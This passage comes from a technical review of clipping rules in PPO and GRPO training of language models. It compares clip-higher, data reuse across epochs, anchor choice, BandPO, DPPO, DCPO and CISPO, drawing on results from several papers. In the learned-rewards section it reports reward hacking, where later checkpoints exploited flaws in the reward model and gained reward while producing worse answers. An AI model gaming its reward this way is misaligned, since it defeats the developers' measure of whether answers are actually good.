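Entropy exploded with all three upper limits when ε_low was 0.1, but with none of them when it was 0.15. The balance between the two limits doesn't explain this. If a token's probability rises to the upper limit and then falls to the lower one, it is multiplied by 1.08 when ε_high is 0.2 and ε_low is 0.1, and by 1.105 when they are 0.3 and 0.15. Entropy exploded only with the first pair, although the second has the stronger upward bias. On this model at least, how soon the lower clip blocks a fall in probability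 mattered more than how large a rise the upper clip allows.

The safe range probably depends on the model and the data. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy still declined at an ε_low of 0.12.

They also trained a version with no clip at all. Its entropy fell but stayed higher than with any other setting except clip-higher. This fits the matched test, where the two clips together lowered entropy. Removing the upper clip should keep entropy higher than raising its limit to 0.28, yet clip-higher ended with more entropy. This is probably because the unclipped run had also lost the lower clip, which helps keep entropy up.

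The unclipped version also did well on accuracy. On mathematics, it had the second-highest average of the five settings for both single-answer accuracy and pass@64. On the programming and instruction-following tests, it came second on single-answer accuracy and first on pass@64. Jin and colleagues conclude that removing the clip doesn't destabilise training when there are few gradient steps per batch. This condition matters because Qi and colleagues saw training collapse without any mask in their stability test.

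### Relaxing one limit for rare tokens

These experiments change a limit for every token, so they can't show which limit matters for rare ones. Qi and colleagues tested this by extending their experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They removed the upper limit, the lower limit or both for tokens with an old probability below 0.1.

Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but entropy then collapsed and the training reward dropped. Removing both worked best, with fast learning and no entropy collapse. Entropy changed in the directions that Park and colleagues predict, since the upper limit pushes entropy down and the lower limit pushes it up.

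Learning sped up most when training could lower the probability of rare tokens faster, a change *DAPO* avoided because it might eliminate those tokens. This result is harder to reconcile with the usual case for clip-higher, which holds that the upper limit keeps useful rare tokens from becoming more probable. If that were the main obstacle to learning, removing the upper limit should have helped most. Qi and colleagues point out this contrast and cite Tajwar and colleagues (2024), who found that lowering the probability of bad answers also sped up learning from human preferences.

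A possible reason is that long answers give rare mistakes many chances to occur. If the model has a 0.1% chance of sampling a token that ruins the solution at each of 1,000 steps, it avoids all such tokens about 37% of the time. Halving the chance at every step raises this to about 61%. With ε_low at 0.2, halving a token's probability takes more than three batches, unless an update overshoots the limit. Without the limit, one batch may be enough.

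But a wrong answer also contains rare tokens that didn't cause the error, and GRPO gives them the same negative advantage. Without a lower limit, training can remove these tokens just as quickly, including some that would have led to correct answers on other attempts. This would explain why reward rose quickly at first and fell after entropy collapsed. It also fits Park and colleagues' result that removing the lower clip for all tokens gave the lowest average accuracy after about 200 steps.

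Clip-higher may therefore help mainly by maintaining entropy while much of the learning comes from updates that lower token probabilities. If so, the upper limit would offset the lower limit's effect on entropy, and the best ε_high would depend on ε_low. Most projects tune ε_high with ε_low fixed at 0.2, which could miss better combinations.

The test is limited evidence against clip-higher. Its baseline already used an upper limit of 0.28, so it shows that relaxing the limit further did little to speed up training, but it doesn't show whether raising it from 0.2 to 0.28 helped. Qi and colleagues also measured training reward on one small model. That reward could rise faster because the model's existing methods became more reliable, whereas *DAPO* introduced clip-higher to preserve a variety of methods over a long run.

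## Epochs, minibatches and stale data

Neither limit can act until the current policy has moved away from the old one. How often the clip blocks updates therefore depends on how many gradient steps training takes on a batch before it generates new answers. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open reasoning models, gives the count as

steps per batch = (batch size ÷ minibatch size) × epochs.

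Suppose token C from the running example appears in one sampled answer and has a positive advantage. Each gradient step raises its log-probability by 0.04 until the upper clip blocks it. Steps on other answers also raise it, because making similar tokens more likely changes parameters that C shares. C's ratio is 1.17 after four steps and 1.22 after five, so its gradient is zero from the sixth step on.

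| Minibatches | Epochs | Steps per batch | Steps at which the clip blocks C (limit 1.2) | With clip-higher (limit 1.28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none | none |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 6 to 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | none | none |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 6 to 32 | 8 to 32 |

With eight minibatches and one epoch, C's answer is used only once. If it falls in one of the last three minibatches, C contributes nothing to training on this batch. With four epochs over the same minibatches, the answer comes up four times, but the clip blocks C every time except possibly the first. With four epochs over an undivided batch, the clip never blocks C. The effect of the number of epochs therefore depends heavily on the number of minibatches and the size of each step.

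Taking eight steps per batch is a long-standing choice. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, used batches of 512 answers, each split into eight minibatches of 64 for one epoch, with a clip of 0.2, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *EPIC* (2026) used the same split in its experiments on reasoning, with eight answers to each of 64 prompts, eight minibatches and one epoch. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of earlier work on summarisation, instead took four epochs over an undivided batch of 512.

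### Rank bias in theorem proving

He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found in *Rewarding the Unlikely* that extra epochs help rare answers, even though more steps give the clip more chances to block rare tokens. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. The model made one pass over 9,600 theorems and wrote 32 proofs for each. On 200 held-out theorems, GRPO raised pass@k considerably for k up to 16, but at large k the trained model did worse than the original.

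Success at large k depends on rare proofs, which they show with a simplified prediction. They ignore the KL penalty and assume that the probability of each correct answer can rise independently. The objective stops rewarding an answer once its ratio reaches 1 + ε, so each correct answer should end up about 1.2 times as likely as before. If the model solves a theorem with probability p, pass@k should become

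1 − (1 − 1.2p)^k.

For p = 1/2, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, while pass@512 is already almost 100%. For p = 1/512, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. GRPO should therefore have improved pass@512 as well.

The prediction uses a single ratio for each answer, as in the paper's objective. The usual token-level clip constrains whole answers much less. If each token in a 20-token proof becomes 20% more likely, the whole proof becomes 38 times as likely. The factor of 1 + ε therefore doesn't generally limit how much GRPO can raise an answer's probability.

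He and colleagues compared the original and trained models on the proofs sampled for the first 800 training problems to see which proofs had become more likely. The probability ratios varied too widely to be useful, so they ranked the proofs for each theorem from most to least likely under the original model. For each rank, they calculated the share of correct proofs whose probability had risen. This share was much higher for the most likely proofs, and the least likely correct proofs almost never gained probability. They call this pattern rank bias, and it also appeared in a toy task with 128 possible actions and a small network.

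The objective does not favour likely answers. Raising the probability of either of two correct answers by a given ratio improves the objective by the same amount, and the rarer answer needs less added probability mass to reach that ratio. He and colleagues therefore suspect a bias in the optimiser. The clip is an unlikely cause because, by their description, the default run took one gradient step per batch, so the clip would have had no effect.

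### Two and three epochs

Later runs added either extra epochs or a reward for unlikely proofs. The table shows how many training problems had at least one correct proof among the 32. Each theorem came up only once in training, so the model had not trained on it before attempting it.

| Run | Epochs | KL coefficient | Problems solved (of 9,600) | Gain over untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | | 7,707 | |
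| Default GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 | +153 |
| Two epochs | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 | +301 |
| Three epochs | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 | +299 |
| Reward for unlikely proofs | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 | +316 |
| Reward for unlikely proofs, two epochs | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 | +358 |

The two-epoch run gained about twice as much as the default, while a third epoch added nothing and a fourth made training unstable. The difference between two of these counts has a standard error of at most about 53 from random sampling of proofs. The 148-problem gap between the default and the two-epoch run is therefore probably more than sampling noise, though results would also vary between training runs.

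He and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. The first steps on a batch push the likely answers past the clip limit, where they no longer contribute to the gradient. Later steps act mainly on rare answers that are still inside the clip range.

They did not measure which answers the clip blocked, and there are two reasons to doubt this account. First, with a token-level clip, rare tokens usually reach the limit before common ones, and improbable proofs tend to contain more rare tokens. Second, extra epochs left the bias in place but strengthened training enough overall that the rarest correct proofs gained too. Taking more gradient steps could have that effect by itself, and so might a higher learning rate with one epoch.

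The KL coefficient also rose from 0.02 to 0.10 in the runs with extra epochs. A control run with one epoch and a coefficient of 0.10 kept pass@k from deteriorating, but it did not improve pass@k substantially over the untrained model or make the rarest correct proofs more likely. He and colleagues therefore treat the stronger penalty as a supporting change. Given this control, the extra epochs probably contributed, but no run combined two epochs with the original coefficient, so extra epochs might help only with a strong penalty.

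### Rewarding unlikely answers

Their preferred remedy is to change the reward. For a group of G answers, they rank the answers from most to least likely under the old policy and multiply the reward of each by

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G.

The most likely correct proof in a group gets a reward of about 0.75 and the least likely gets about 1, while wrong proofs still get 0. Training with this reward for one epoch solved slightly more problems than training without it for two or three. It also took less time. Generating and checking a batch took about 120 seconds and each epoch of updates took another 70, so a second epoch made each batch take about 37% longer.

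Combining the new reward with two epochs reversed the rank bias, so rare correct proofs became more likely to gain probability than common ones. The number of distinct proofs per batch fell at first and then recovered, but kept falling in the other runs. In a larger experiment on 11,000 theorems, this combination raised pass@128 on held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning version of the model scored 87.5%.

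When nearly every answer in the group is correct, the method used by He and colleagues can push a correct answer down, although they say that correctness still determines the direction. If 31 of 32 proofs are correct, the average reward is about 0.84, so the most likely correct proof, with a reward of 0.75, has a negative advantage. The method therefore changes the training objective, whereas extra epochs do not change the reward.

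### Reuse and the loss of entropy

Reusing data had the opposite effect in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. Its baseline trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B without a KL penalty, taking one gradient step on each batch of 64 prompts with 16 answers per prompt. Other runs took two or four steps per batch, by splitting the batch into minibatches or repeating it for more epochs. In all of them, entropy fell close to zero within a few batches and test accuracy no longer improved consistently. With one step per batch, accuracy improved more slowly at first but ended higher.

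Smaller minibatches also make the gradient noisier, so the researchers ran one-step versions with batches of 32 and 16 prompts, matching the minibatch sizes in the other runs. Entropy did not collapse early in these versions. A run with 256 prompts and four steps lost entropy at least as fast as one with 64, so a larger batch did not prevent the collapse. The researchers conclude that the main cause is probably data from an older policy.

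But the clip also starts to act at the second step, so these runs confound its effect with that of older data. They used a clip limit of 0.2 on each side, which should lower entropy according to Park and colleagues' analysis.

In a better comparison, Jin and colleagues took one, two or four steps per batch under two clip settings. More steps made entropy fall faster with both limits at 0.2, but rise faster with clip-higher. Older data therefore doesn't always lower entropy. The clip setting influences whether entropy rises or falls, and additional steps make the change larger. The Skywork researchers also found that a suitably raised upper limit could stabilise entropy and improve test performance when they took several steps per batch.

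Larger runs fit the same pattern. Qi and colleagues trained five configurations with four or eight steps per batch, and GRPO with an ε_high of 0.27 led to excessively high entropy in all of them. An ε_high that works with one or two steps per batch may therefore be too loose with eight.

Jin and colleagues found that reusing data for extra steps raised the training reward but improved average accuracy on mathematics tests by less than one percentage point. Average pass@64 fell on both mathematics and other tasks, which they suggest may be overfitting.

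Reusing a batch seems to require some limit on how far the policy can move. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) compares several algorithms, including DG, which uses neither probability ratios nor any other limit on how far an update can go. With four epochs per batch instead of one, DG did worse in seven of eight settings. When it was used to train a small transformer to copy sequences in reverse, the error rose from 2.0% to 48.3%. PPO and GRPO were much more stable under the same reuse. An early study of preference training, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), found that more passes over each batch typically made PPO more stable.

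### Why the results might differ

The number of steps alone can't explain the difference between the Lean results and the loss of entropy elsewhere, because both sets of main experiments compared one step with two to four. The KL penalty is a more likely explanation, since the Lean runs with extra epochs used a coefficient of 0.10 and the Skywork runs had no penalty. GRPO also keeps applying its penalty to tokens whose reward gradient the clip has blocked, so extra epochs in the Lean runs added steps that pulled the policy back towards the reference model and its wider range of proofs.

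*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect support. It studies rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for being different. In simulations with up to eight epochs per batch, clipped updates ended within 0.074 of the predicted policy, measured as the sum of absolute differences in probability (a total variation of at most 0.037). So reusing a batch does not have to concentrate the policy much when the objective has a term that favours variety.

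The length of the runs may also matter. He and colleagues generated about 600 batches, whereas the Skywork baseline ran for 2,700 steps. Faster learning can outweigh a loss of variety in a short run, but if training continues, further improvement eventually depends on answers the model has stopped sampling.

The tasks also differ in answer length. The Lean proofs had at most 512 tokens, while the Skywork answers could have 16,000. In the theoretical bound, the penalty for a given change in policy grows with roughly the square of the answer's length, so it is about a thousand times larger at 16,000 tokens than at 512. The bound is too loose to predict actual losses, but it gives a reason why older data would do more harm in long reasoning.

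Finally, the experiments measured different things. He and colleagues counted solved theorems and distinct proofs, while the other groups measured token entropy. The rarest tokens contribute very little to entropy, so it could fall while some rare proofs became more likely. Running the Lean experiment with two epochs and a coefficient of 0.02, or the Skywork one with a strong KL penalty, would show how much the results depend on the penalty. Until then, the Skywork runs and those of Jin and colleagues are better evidence of what reuse does on its own, because they changed fewer things at once.

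### A thousand steps on one batch

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested a far more extreme case, 1,024 gradient steps per batch. This reduces the time spent switching between generating answers and training. A run of 4,096 steps needs only four rounds of generation, compared with 1,024 rounds at four steps per batch, which they describe as typical.

With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the clip blocked a growing share of tokens on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and accuracy levelled off early. The limits apply to each batch, so the clip lets a token's probability move further in a run with more batches. A token that reaches the upper limit in each of four batches becomes only about twice as likely (1.2⁴ = 2.07), while token C would need a 129-fold rise to reach its tilted target. Overshooting and updates on other tokens can raise its probability further, but with so few batches,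 a limit meant to control the pace of training can also restrict how far it gets.

Tian and colleagues then widened the clip range to [0, 5], which removes the lower limit. The model learned quickly at first, but training later collapsed. Before the collapse, the average ratio of tokens with negative advantages fell sharply, because hundreds of steps kept lowering the probability of the same sampled answers.

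When a negative-advantage token's ratio fell below a tiny threshold, such as 0.0001, blocking updates to the later tokens in the same answer prevented the collapse. Blocking the update to the low-ratio token itself did not. The gradient is multiplied by the ratio, so that update was already very weak.

A token's ratio does not account for how likely the current policy is to produce the text before that token. If one token's ratio has fallen to 0.0001 and all earlier ratios are 1, the current policy reaches the text after that token only one ten-thousandth as often as the old policy did. But GRPO still gives full weight to a later token with a ratio of 1. Much of the training is then on text that the current policy would almost never write.

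The paper's solution is to discard every negative-advantage answer that contains such a token. With this rule and the wide clip range, training with 1,024 steps per batch matched or exceeded standard GRPO's average accuracy for four of five models, and training ran about 1.5 times as fast. Old data can therefore remain useful for much longer than the standard clip allows, but a wider range needs another safeguard.

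### Ratios that start away from 1

Clipping can occur even on the first gradient step if the answers come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained. This can happen with asynchronous generation, as in Mistral's system, where sampling continues while training updates the model. If C's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.00125 since the sampler last received new weights, its ratio starts at 1.25, and the ordinary upper clip blocks its gradient before the batch has contributed to any update.

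The other cause is the numerical mismatch between the training program and the separate, faster software that systems usually use to generate text. Qi and colleagues measured that this mismatch makes the ratios of rare tokens especially volatile. Suppose the training program gives a token a probability of 0.001. The table shows how small errors in the sampler's probability for that token change how far the training probability can move before clipping applies.

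| Sampler's probability | Starting ratio | Largest rise before the upper clip acts | Largest fall before the lower clip acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00080 | 1.25 | none | 36% |
| 0.00100 | 1.00 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.00125 | 0.80 | 50% | none |

Noise from rounding errors can leave a rare token's probability with no room to move in one direction before it is clipped, and with extra room in the other. Some rare tokens are therefore clipped even though training hasn't moved them too far.

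### Which old policy to use as the anchor

The training program can avoid this noise by recomputing the old policy's probabilities before the first update. The ratio then compares the current policy with these recomputed values, so it starts at 1 for every token. Many open-source systems do this. The alternative is to compare the current policy with the probabilities the sampler used.

Qi and colleagues compared the two anchors in their stability test on a 1.5B model, with four gradient steps per batch. MiniRL, which used recomputed probabilities for its clip, collapsed as the gap between the sampling and training programs grew. Their own method, which limits the divergence between the policies instead of the ratio, had trained stably, but it also collapsed when they changed only its anchor to the recomputed policy. Their minimal mask against large falls in probability stopped working too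 when they measured the falls from the recomputed policy.

A likely reason is that the clip can't respond to the gap between the programs when the anchor is recomputed. Every ratio returns to 1 at the start of the next batch, however large the gap is. With the sampler as the anchor, the clip blocks updates that would widen a gap already beyond the limit. This also makes the recomputation unnecessary, and Qi and colleagues estimate that skipping it would cut training compute by about 25%.

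The test was deliberately harsh, using a low-precision number format to expose numerical problems. *Olmo 3* also uses the recomputed anchor, with a capped correction for the mismatch. Its developers trained successful models this way, although a similar combination collapsed even sooner than plain MiniRL in the stability test. The recomputed anchor is therefore risky when the mismatch is large, but it does not always fail.

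When the ratio is clipped, both choices of denominator have a drawback for rare tokens. Using the sampler's probabilities measures the clip against the policy that produced the data, but rounding errors can then block useful updates. Using recomputed probabilities removes that noise, but the sampler's and trainer's probabilities may then diverge.

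## Limits that depend on the token's probability

With the usual clip-higher settings, a token that starts a batch at probability 0.001 keeps its gradient only between 0.0008 and 0.00128, while a token at 0.9 can fall to 0.72 or rise to 1. Several methods replace these fixed ratio limits with ones that widen as the old probability falls. Most of them keep the rest of PPO unchanged, including the one-sided mask that never blocks a move back towards a ratio of 1.

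### A clip range from a KL bound

Wang and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019 for small control problems and called it trust-region-guided PPO. They wanted to improve exploration, because in their three-action example the fixed clip let a common second-best action crowd out a rarer best one. Their method gives each state a budget δ for the divergence KL(π_old‖π). For each sampled action, it then finds the largest and smallest ratios that any policy within the budget could produce. If the action's old probability is p, these are the two solutions r of

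p log(1/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − rp)) = δ.

At δ = 0.05, an action with probability 0.001 can rise 54-fold, to about 0.054. It has almost no lower limit, since the smaller solution is a ratio of about 10⁻²². For an action with probability 0.9, the solutions correspond to probabilities of 0.78 and 0.97. But Wang and colleagues never let the range become narrower than PPO's own, so with ε = 0.2 this action can still fall to 0.72 and has no effective upper limit.

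The equation has no simple closed-form solution, but the limits depend only on p and δ, so a program can compute them in advance. A million training steps took 25 minutes, compared with 24 for PPO.

On two simple choice problems with ten runs each, PPO got stuck on a second-best option in 30% of runs with discrete actions and 20% with continuous ones. The new method and a policy gradient without a clip both found the best option in almost every run, which suggests that the fixed limits caused PPO's failures. On six simulated robotics tasks, the new method earned a higher average reward than PPO on five and a lower one on the sixth. On four of the six, it reached a set score in about 60% as many steps as PPO. Raising ε to 0.6 for every action failed on most tasks, so the benefit came from widening the range selectively.

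Wang and colleagues' way of setting δ does not carry over to language models. In their robotics runs, they derived δ from ε so that the largest KL divergence would match PPO's. For discrete actions, their formula uses the probability of the most probable sampled action with a positive advantage. With ε = 0.2, δ grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.833, and the formula is undefined above that value. Most tokens in a language model's answers are more probable than that, so later methods set δ directly.

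### Fixing one token and rescaling the rest

In *BandPO*, Li and colleagues extend the approach to language models and to other measures of divergence. They take a sampled token with old probability p and fix its new probability at rp. The other tokens must then share the remaining 1 − rp. Of all the ways to share it, the one that stays closest to the old policy multiplies every other token's probability by the same factor,

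c = (1 − rp)/(1 − p).

Any less even split would increase the divergence, because the divergence measures are convex. This reduces a search over roughly 100,000 token probabilities to solving an equation with one unknown, r.

For total variation, the answer is simple. The sampled token gains (r − 1)p and the others lose the same total, so the total variation is p|r − 1|. Setting this equal to δ gives the limits

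r = 1 ± δ/p,

cut off at 0 and 1/p so that the new probability stays between 0 and 1. Every token can therefore move by the same absolute amount. At δ = 0.05, token C of the running example can rise from 0.001 to 0.051, in which case A falls from 0.90 to 0.855 and B from 0.099 to 0.094. C can also fall to zero. A, if sampled, can move between 0.85 and 0.95.

Limiting Pearson's χ² divergence to δ also gives closed-form limits on the ratio, 1 ± √(δ(1 − p)/p). This divergence equals the mean squared ratio minus 1, so limiting it directly limits the noise in the surrogate. At δ = 0.1, a token with probability 0.001 can rise to 0.011 or fall to zero, while a token with probability 0.9 can move between 0.805 and 0.995.

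For KL divergence, Li and colleagues derive the same equation that Wang and colleagues used and solve it numerically by bisection. But Li and colleagues let the limits become tighter than PPO's. At δ = 0.05, a token's probability that starts at 0.9 can only move between 0.78 and 0.97.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters for rare tokens. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the reverse direction, KL(π‖π_old), for whole answers, and notes that the guarantee behind trust regions holds in both directions. If we apply the reverse direction to a single token with the same δ of 0.05, a token at 0.001 can fall to zero but can rise only to about 0.023, less than half as far as with the forward direction.

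All these limits assume that the unsampled tokens change in the most favourable way. If a token's ratio is beyond its limit, the policy has certainly left the trust region, but the policy may also have left it when the ratio is within the limit, because the other tokens may have changed unevenly. For example, A and B could swap probabilities while C stays at 0.001.

### BandPO's scores

Li and colleagues compared the KL version, with δ = 0.05, with GRPO, with both limits at 0.2. The table gives average scores over AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, from the same experiments as the clip-higher scores.

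| Model | mean@32, GRPO | mean@32, BandPO | Gain over GRPO | Gain over clip-higher | Gain in pass@32 over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 40.4 | +3.0 | +0.9 | +5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 22.0 | +4.4 | +1.5 | +9.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 51.4 | +2.4 | +3.1 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 47.4 | +3.3 | +0.8 | +3.0 |

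BandPO has a higher mean@32 than clip-higher on all four models, but on three of them clip-higher alone accounts for most of the gain over GRPO. On the 7B model, where clip-higher did slightly worse than GRPO, BandPO raised mean@32 but barely changed pass@32, which rose from 66.8% to 67.1%. Both methods solved 95% of the AMC problems at least once in 32 attempts, so any improvement in pass@32 had to come from the two AIME tests.

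The advantage over clip-higher also depends on δ. On the 3B model, mean@32 was 22.0 at δ = 0.05 but 20.4 at 0.03 and 20.3 at 0.10, both slightly below clip-higher's 20.5. On the 7B model, all three values beat clip-higher on mean@32, but pass@32 fell from 69.4 to 67.1 to 64.7 as δ increased, so giving rare tokens more room doesn't necessarily make the solutions more varied. Li and colleagues compared these values on the same tests as their main results, which probably makes the recommended setting of 0.05 look slightly better than it is.

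On the 3B model, BandPO's overall clip rate was close to symmetric GRPO's, but BandPO almost eliminated upper clipping of tokens with probabilities below 0.2. Entropy ended at about 0.2, versus 0.02 for GRPO. Clip-higher kept entropy at a similar level to BandPO, so higher entropy alone can't explain BandPO's accuracy gain over clip-higher. Part of the gain may come from tighter limits on common tokens, since accuracy fell when Li and colleagues loosened those limits. The loosened version is close to the rule in trust-region-guided PPO, which never sets limits tighter than the fixed clip.

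### A mask based on estimated divergence

Qi and colleagues keep the ratio as the weight on each token's gradient but use a divergence D to decide when to block it. Their method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), has the mask

- M = 0 if A > 0, r > 1 and D > δ
- M = 0 if A < 0, r < 1 and D > δ
- M = 1 otherwise

Computing D exactly would require both policies' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, which takes too much memory. The simplest version therefore treats each state as having two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. The total variation between the two policies is then

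D = |π_old(a|s) − π(a|s)|.

At δ = 0.2, the value used in most of the larger runs, a token with probability 0.001 can rise to 0.201 or fall to zero. A token with probability 0.9 can fall to 0.7 or rise to 1.

DPPO's mask is equivalent to BandPO's total variation limit, because |π_old − π| exceeds δ exactly when the ratio passes 1 ± δ/p. The KL versions also match, and both groups set δ to 0.05. If both methods measure from the same old policy, they block the same updates. DPPO needs less computation because it only compares the current divergence with δ, whereas BandPO first solves for the ratio at which they are equal. Two groups have therefore tested essentially the same rule on different models, and both found that it beat clip-higher.

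The two-outcome estimate can't detect the swap between A and B. Qi and colleagues also tried a version that would detect it, by tracking the 20 most probable tokens separately and grouping the rest. In one training run, the top 20 held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. The two versions performed about equally well when training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, so large hidden swaps were evidently not a major problem there.

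### DPPO in small and large runs

The stability test used 1,460 problems that the starting model could already solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% training accuracy. DPPO came close with both total variation (δ = 0.15) and KL divergence, and the gap between the sampling and training programs stayed small. The methods that Qi and colleagues describe as collapsing either had no mask or measured changes from the recomputed old policy. The test is therefore good evidence for limiting changes from the sampling policy, but weaker evidence for limiting divergence instead of the ratio.

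The larger runs are more informative on this point because every method used the same anchor. Qi and colleagues trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems in five configurations: Qwen3-8B-Base and four versions of a 30B mixture-of-experts model. One of the four replayed the sampler's choice of experts during training to reduce numerical mismatch, and another trained only a small set of added parameters. DPPO's reward rose faster than that of GRPO with an ε_high of 0.27, and its final scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 were higher. GRPO collapsed when training started from an already trained reasoning model. DPPO without expert replay also outperformed the baselines that used it.

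Qi and colleagues attribute these results partly to ratio clipping restraining common tokens too little. Their main total variation setting doesn't support this. With a lower limit of 0.8 on the ratio, a token can lose at most a fifth of its probability, which is never more than 0.2. The total variation threshold of 0.2 therefore allows every fall that the ratio clip allows, including the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 that they use to illustrate the danger. For rises, the threshold is tighter only at probabilities between about 0.74 and 0.8, and by less than 0.02.

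In the four configurations that used this setting, DPPO must have been more stable for some other reason. The reason may be entropy, which stayed moderate with DPPO but not with GRPO. DPPO loosens the lower limit as well as the upper one, and a looser lower limit reduces entropy. The KL version does restrain common tokens more, and would block the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, so both this restraint and the moderate entropy may have made it more stable.

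A poorly chosen upper limit, ε_high, might also have made GRPO look worse. Qi and colleagues checked this by varying ε_high on the 30B base model, and every DPPO setting they tried beat every GRPO setting. DPPO was also less sensitive to its threshold and performed well with total variation limits from 0.10 to 0.20 and KL limits from 0.05 to 0.15. But Qi and colleagues kept GRPO's lower limit at 0.2. In their earlier test, which relaxed one limit at a time, the lower limit mattered more for early learning, so a better-tuned lower limit might close part of the gap.

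### Learned rewards

Qi and colleagues also tested DPPO with a reward model trained on human preferences, using Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For both models, reward rose faster and ended higher than with GRPO.

The result was also checked in a further run with the Qwen model on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares a system's answers with those of a reference system. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' preference for longer answers.

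| Model | Reward at step 150 | Reward at step 450 | Length-controlled win rate at step 150 | Raw win rate at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 59.4% | 69.4% |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 45.2 | 77.1% | 72.2% |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 70.3 | 80.9% | 79.9% |

At step 150, DPPO had already passed the reward that GRPO would reach at step 450, and its answers won more comparisons. Qi and colleagues report win rates from this step because later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval despite having higher rewards. They attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward model. Looser limits helped the model gain reward quickly, but when the reward is imperfect, faster optimisation can also lead to reward hacking sooner. Comparing the methods at equal reward would show whether DPPO produces better answers or only reaches the same quality faster.

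### Limits based on variance

*DCPO* starts from the noise that ratio weights add to the surrogate. It limits the product of a token's relative change and its new probability, |(r − 1)π(a|s)|. Since the new probability is r times the old one, this gives a quadratic equation in r. With q as the old probability, the limits are

- lower: ½ + ½√(max(1 − 4ε_low/q, 0))
- upper: ½ + ½√(1 + 4ε_high/q)

The method also caps the upper limit at 10. For example, if both ε values are 0.2, the formula gives an upper limit of 14.7 for a token with probability 0.001. The cap reduces this to 10, so the token can rise to 0.01. The lower limit never goes below one half, so the token can't fall below 0.0005 without losing its gradient. A token with probability 0.9 can fall to 0.60 and has no effective upper limit.

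For rare tokens, the upper limit grows as 1/√q, more slowly than the 1/q of the total variation rule. The floor of one half is a larger difference, because the other rules in this family let a rare token's probability fall almost to zero in one batch.

The full system also changes how it calculates advantages and averages the loss. Compared with GRPO, it raised mean@32, averaged over AMC 2023 and the two AIME tests, by 0.8 to 7.7 points on four Qwen2.5 models. Compared with *DAPO*, which already uses clip-higher, the differences were much smaller, at +0.4, −0.4, +2.8 and +0.1 points. But *DAPO*, which uses dynamic sampling, generated three to five times as many answers for the same number of updates.

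An ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B added each change to GRPO separately. The new clip limits alone outperformed GRPO and *DAPO*, but so did the new loss average alone, which leaves the clip unchanged. The full system clipped about a tenth as many tokens as the baselines, but this mainly confirms that its limits are wider.

Nearly all the scores for these methods come from the groups that developed them. Each group compares its own rule with fixed limits, and none of the three language-model papers compares its rule's accuracy with that of another group's rule. *BandPO* plots its limits next to those of *DCPO* but does not train a model with *DCPO*'s limits. The AIME tests are also small, so differences of a point or two between papers can't show which method is better.

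### Keeping every gradient but capping its weight

*MiniMax-M1* took a different approach with a method called CISPO. Its developers wanted the reasoning words that the clip removed, such as "Wait", to keep contributing. CISPO has no mask. It gives each token the gradient

min(r, C) × A × ∇log π(a|s),

where C is a fixed cap. Suppose the token C of the running example has risen from 0.001 to 0.01 and still has a positive advantage. Ordinary clipping gives its gradient a weight of zero, and the uncapped surrogate gives it a weight of 10. CISPO with a cap of 3 gives it a weight of 3, so its probability continues to rise.

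CISPO does not limit how far a token's probability can move in one batch, whether it starts at 0.001 or 0.9. A cap of C on the ratio affects only tokens that start below a probability of 1/C, since no other token's ratio can exceed C. With a cap of 3, those are the tokens that start below one third. A token that starts at 0.9 can lose nearly all its probability without CISPO blocking it, although its weight shrinks in proportion to the ratio.

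CISPO with a cap of 3 was the unmasked, capped method that collapsed early in the stability test. The larger runs used a cap of 5, and Qi and colleagues report that CISPO had problems in three of the five configurations. It collapsed suddenly on the 30B base model without expert replay, declined on the 8B model and fluctuated in the run with added parameters. This is probably because CISPO blocks none of the large falls in probability that caused collapse in the stability test.

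Qi and colleagues agree with MiniMax that the discarded gradients of rare tokens are useful, but disagree about whether training can do without any limit. Their results favour keeping one, at least for common tokens, but don't show that CISPO is always less stable than GRPO. In the configuration that started from a trained reasoning model, the only method they report as collapsing is GRPO.

Numerical mismatch may explain part of the difference between the two groups. The stability test deliberately used a low-precision number format, and CISPO's worst failure in the larger runs came on a mixture-of-experts model without expert replay. CISPO might remain stable for longer in a system whose sampling and training programs agree closely. Testing this would require runs that vary the mismatch and the cap separately, preferably conducted by a group that isn't proposing a competing method.

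### The cost of wider limits

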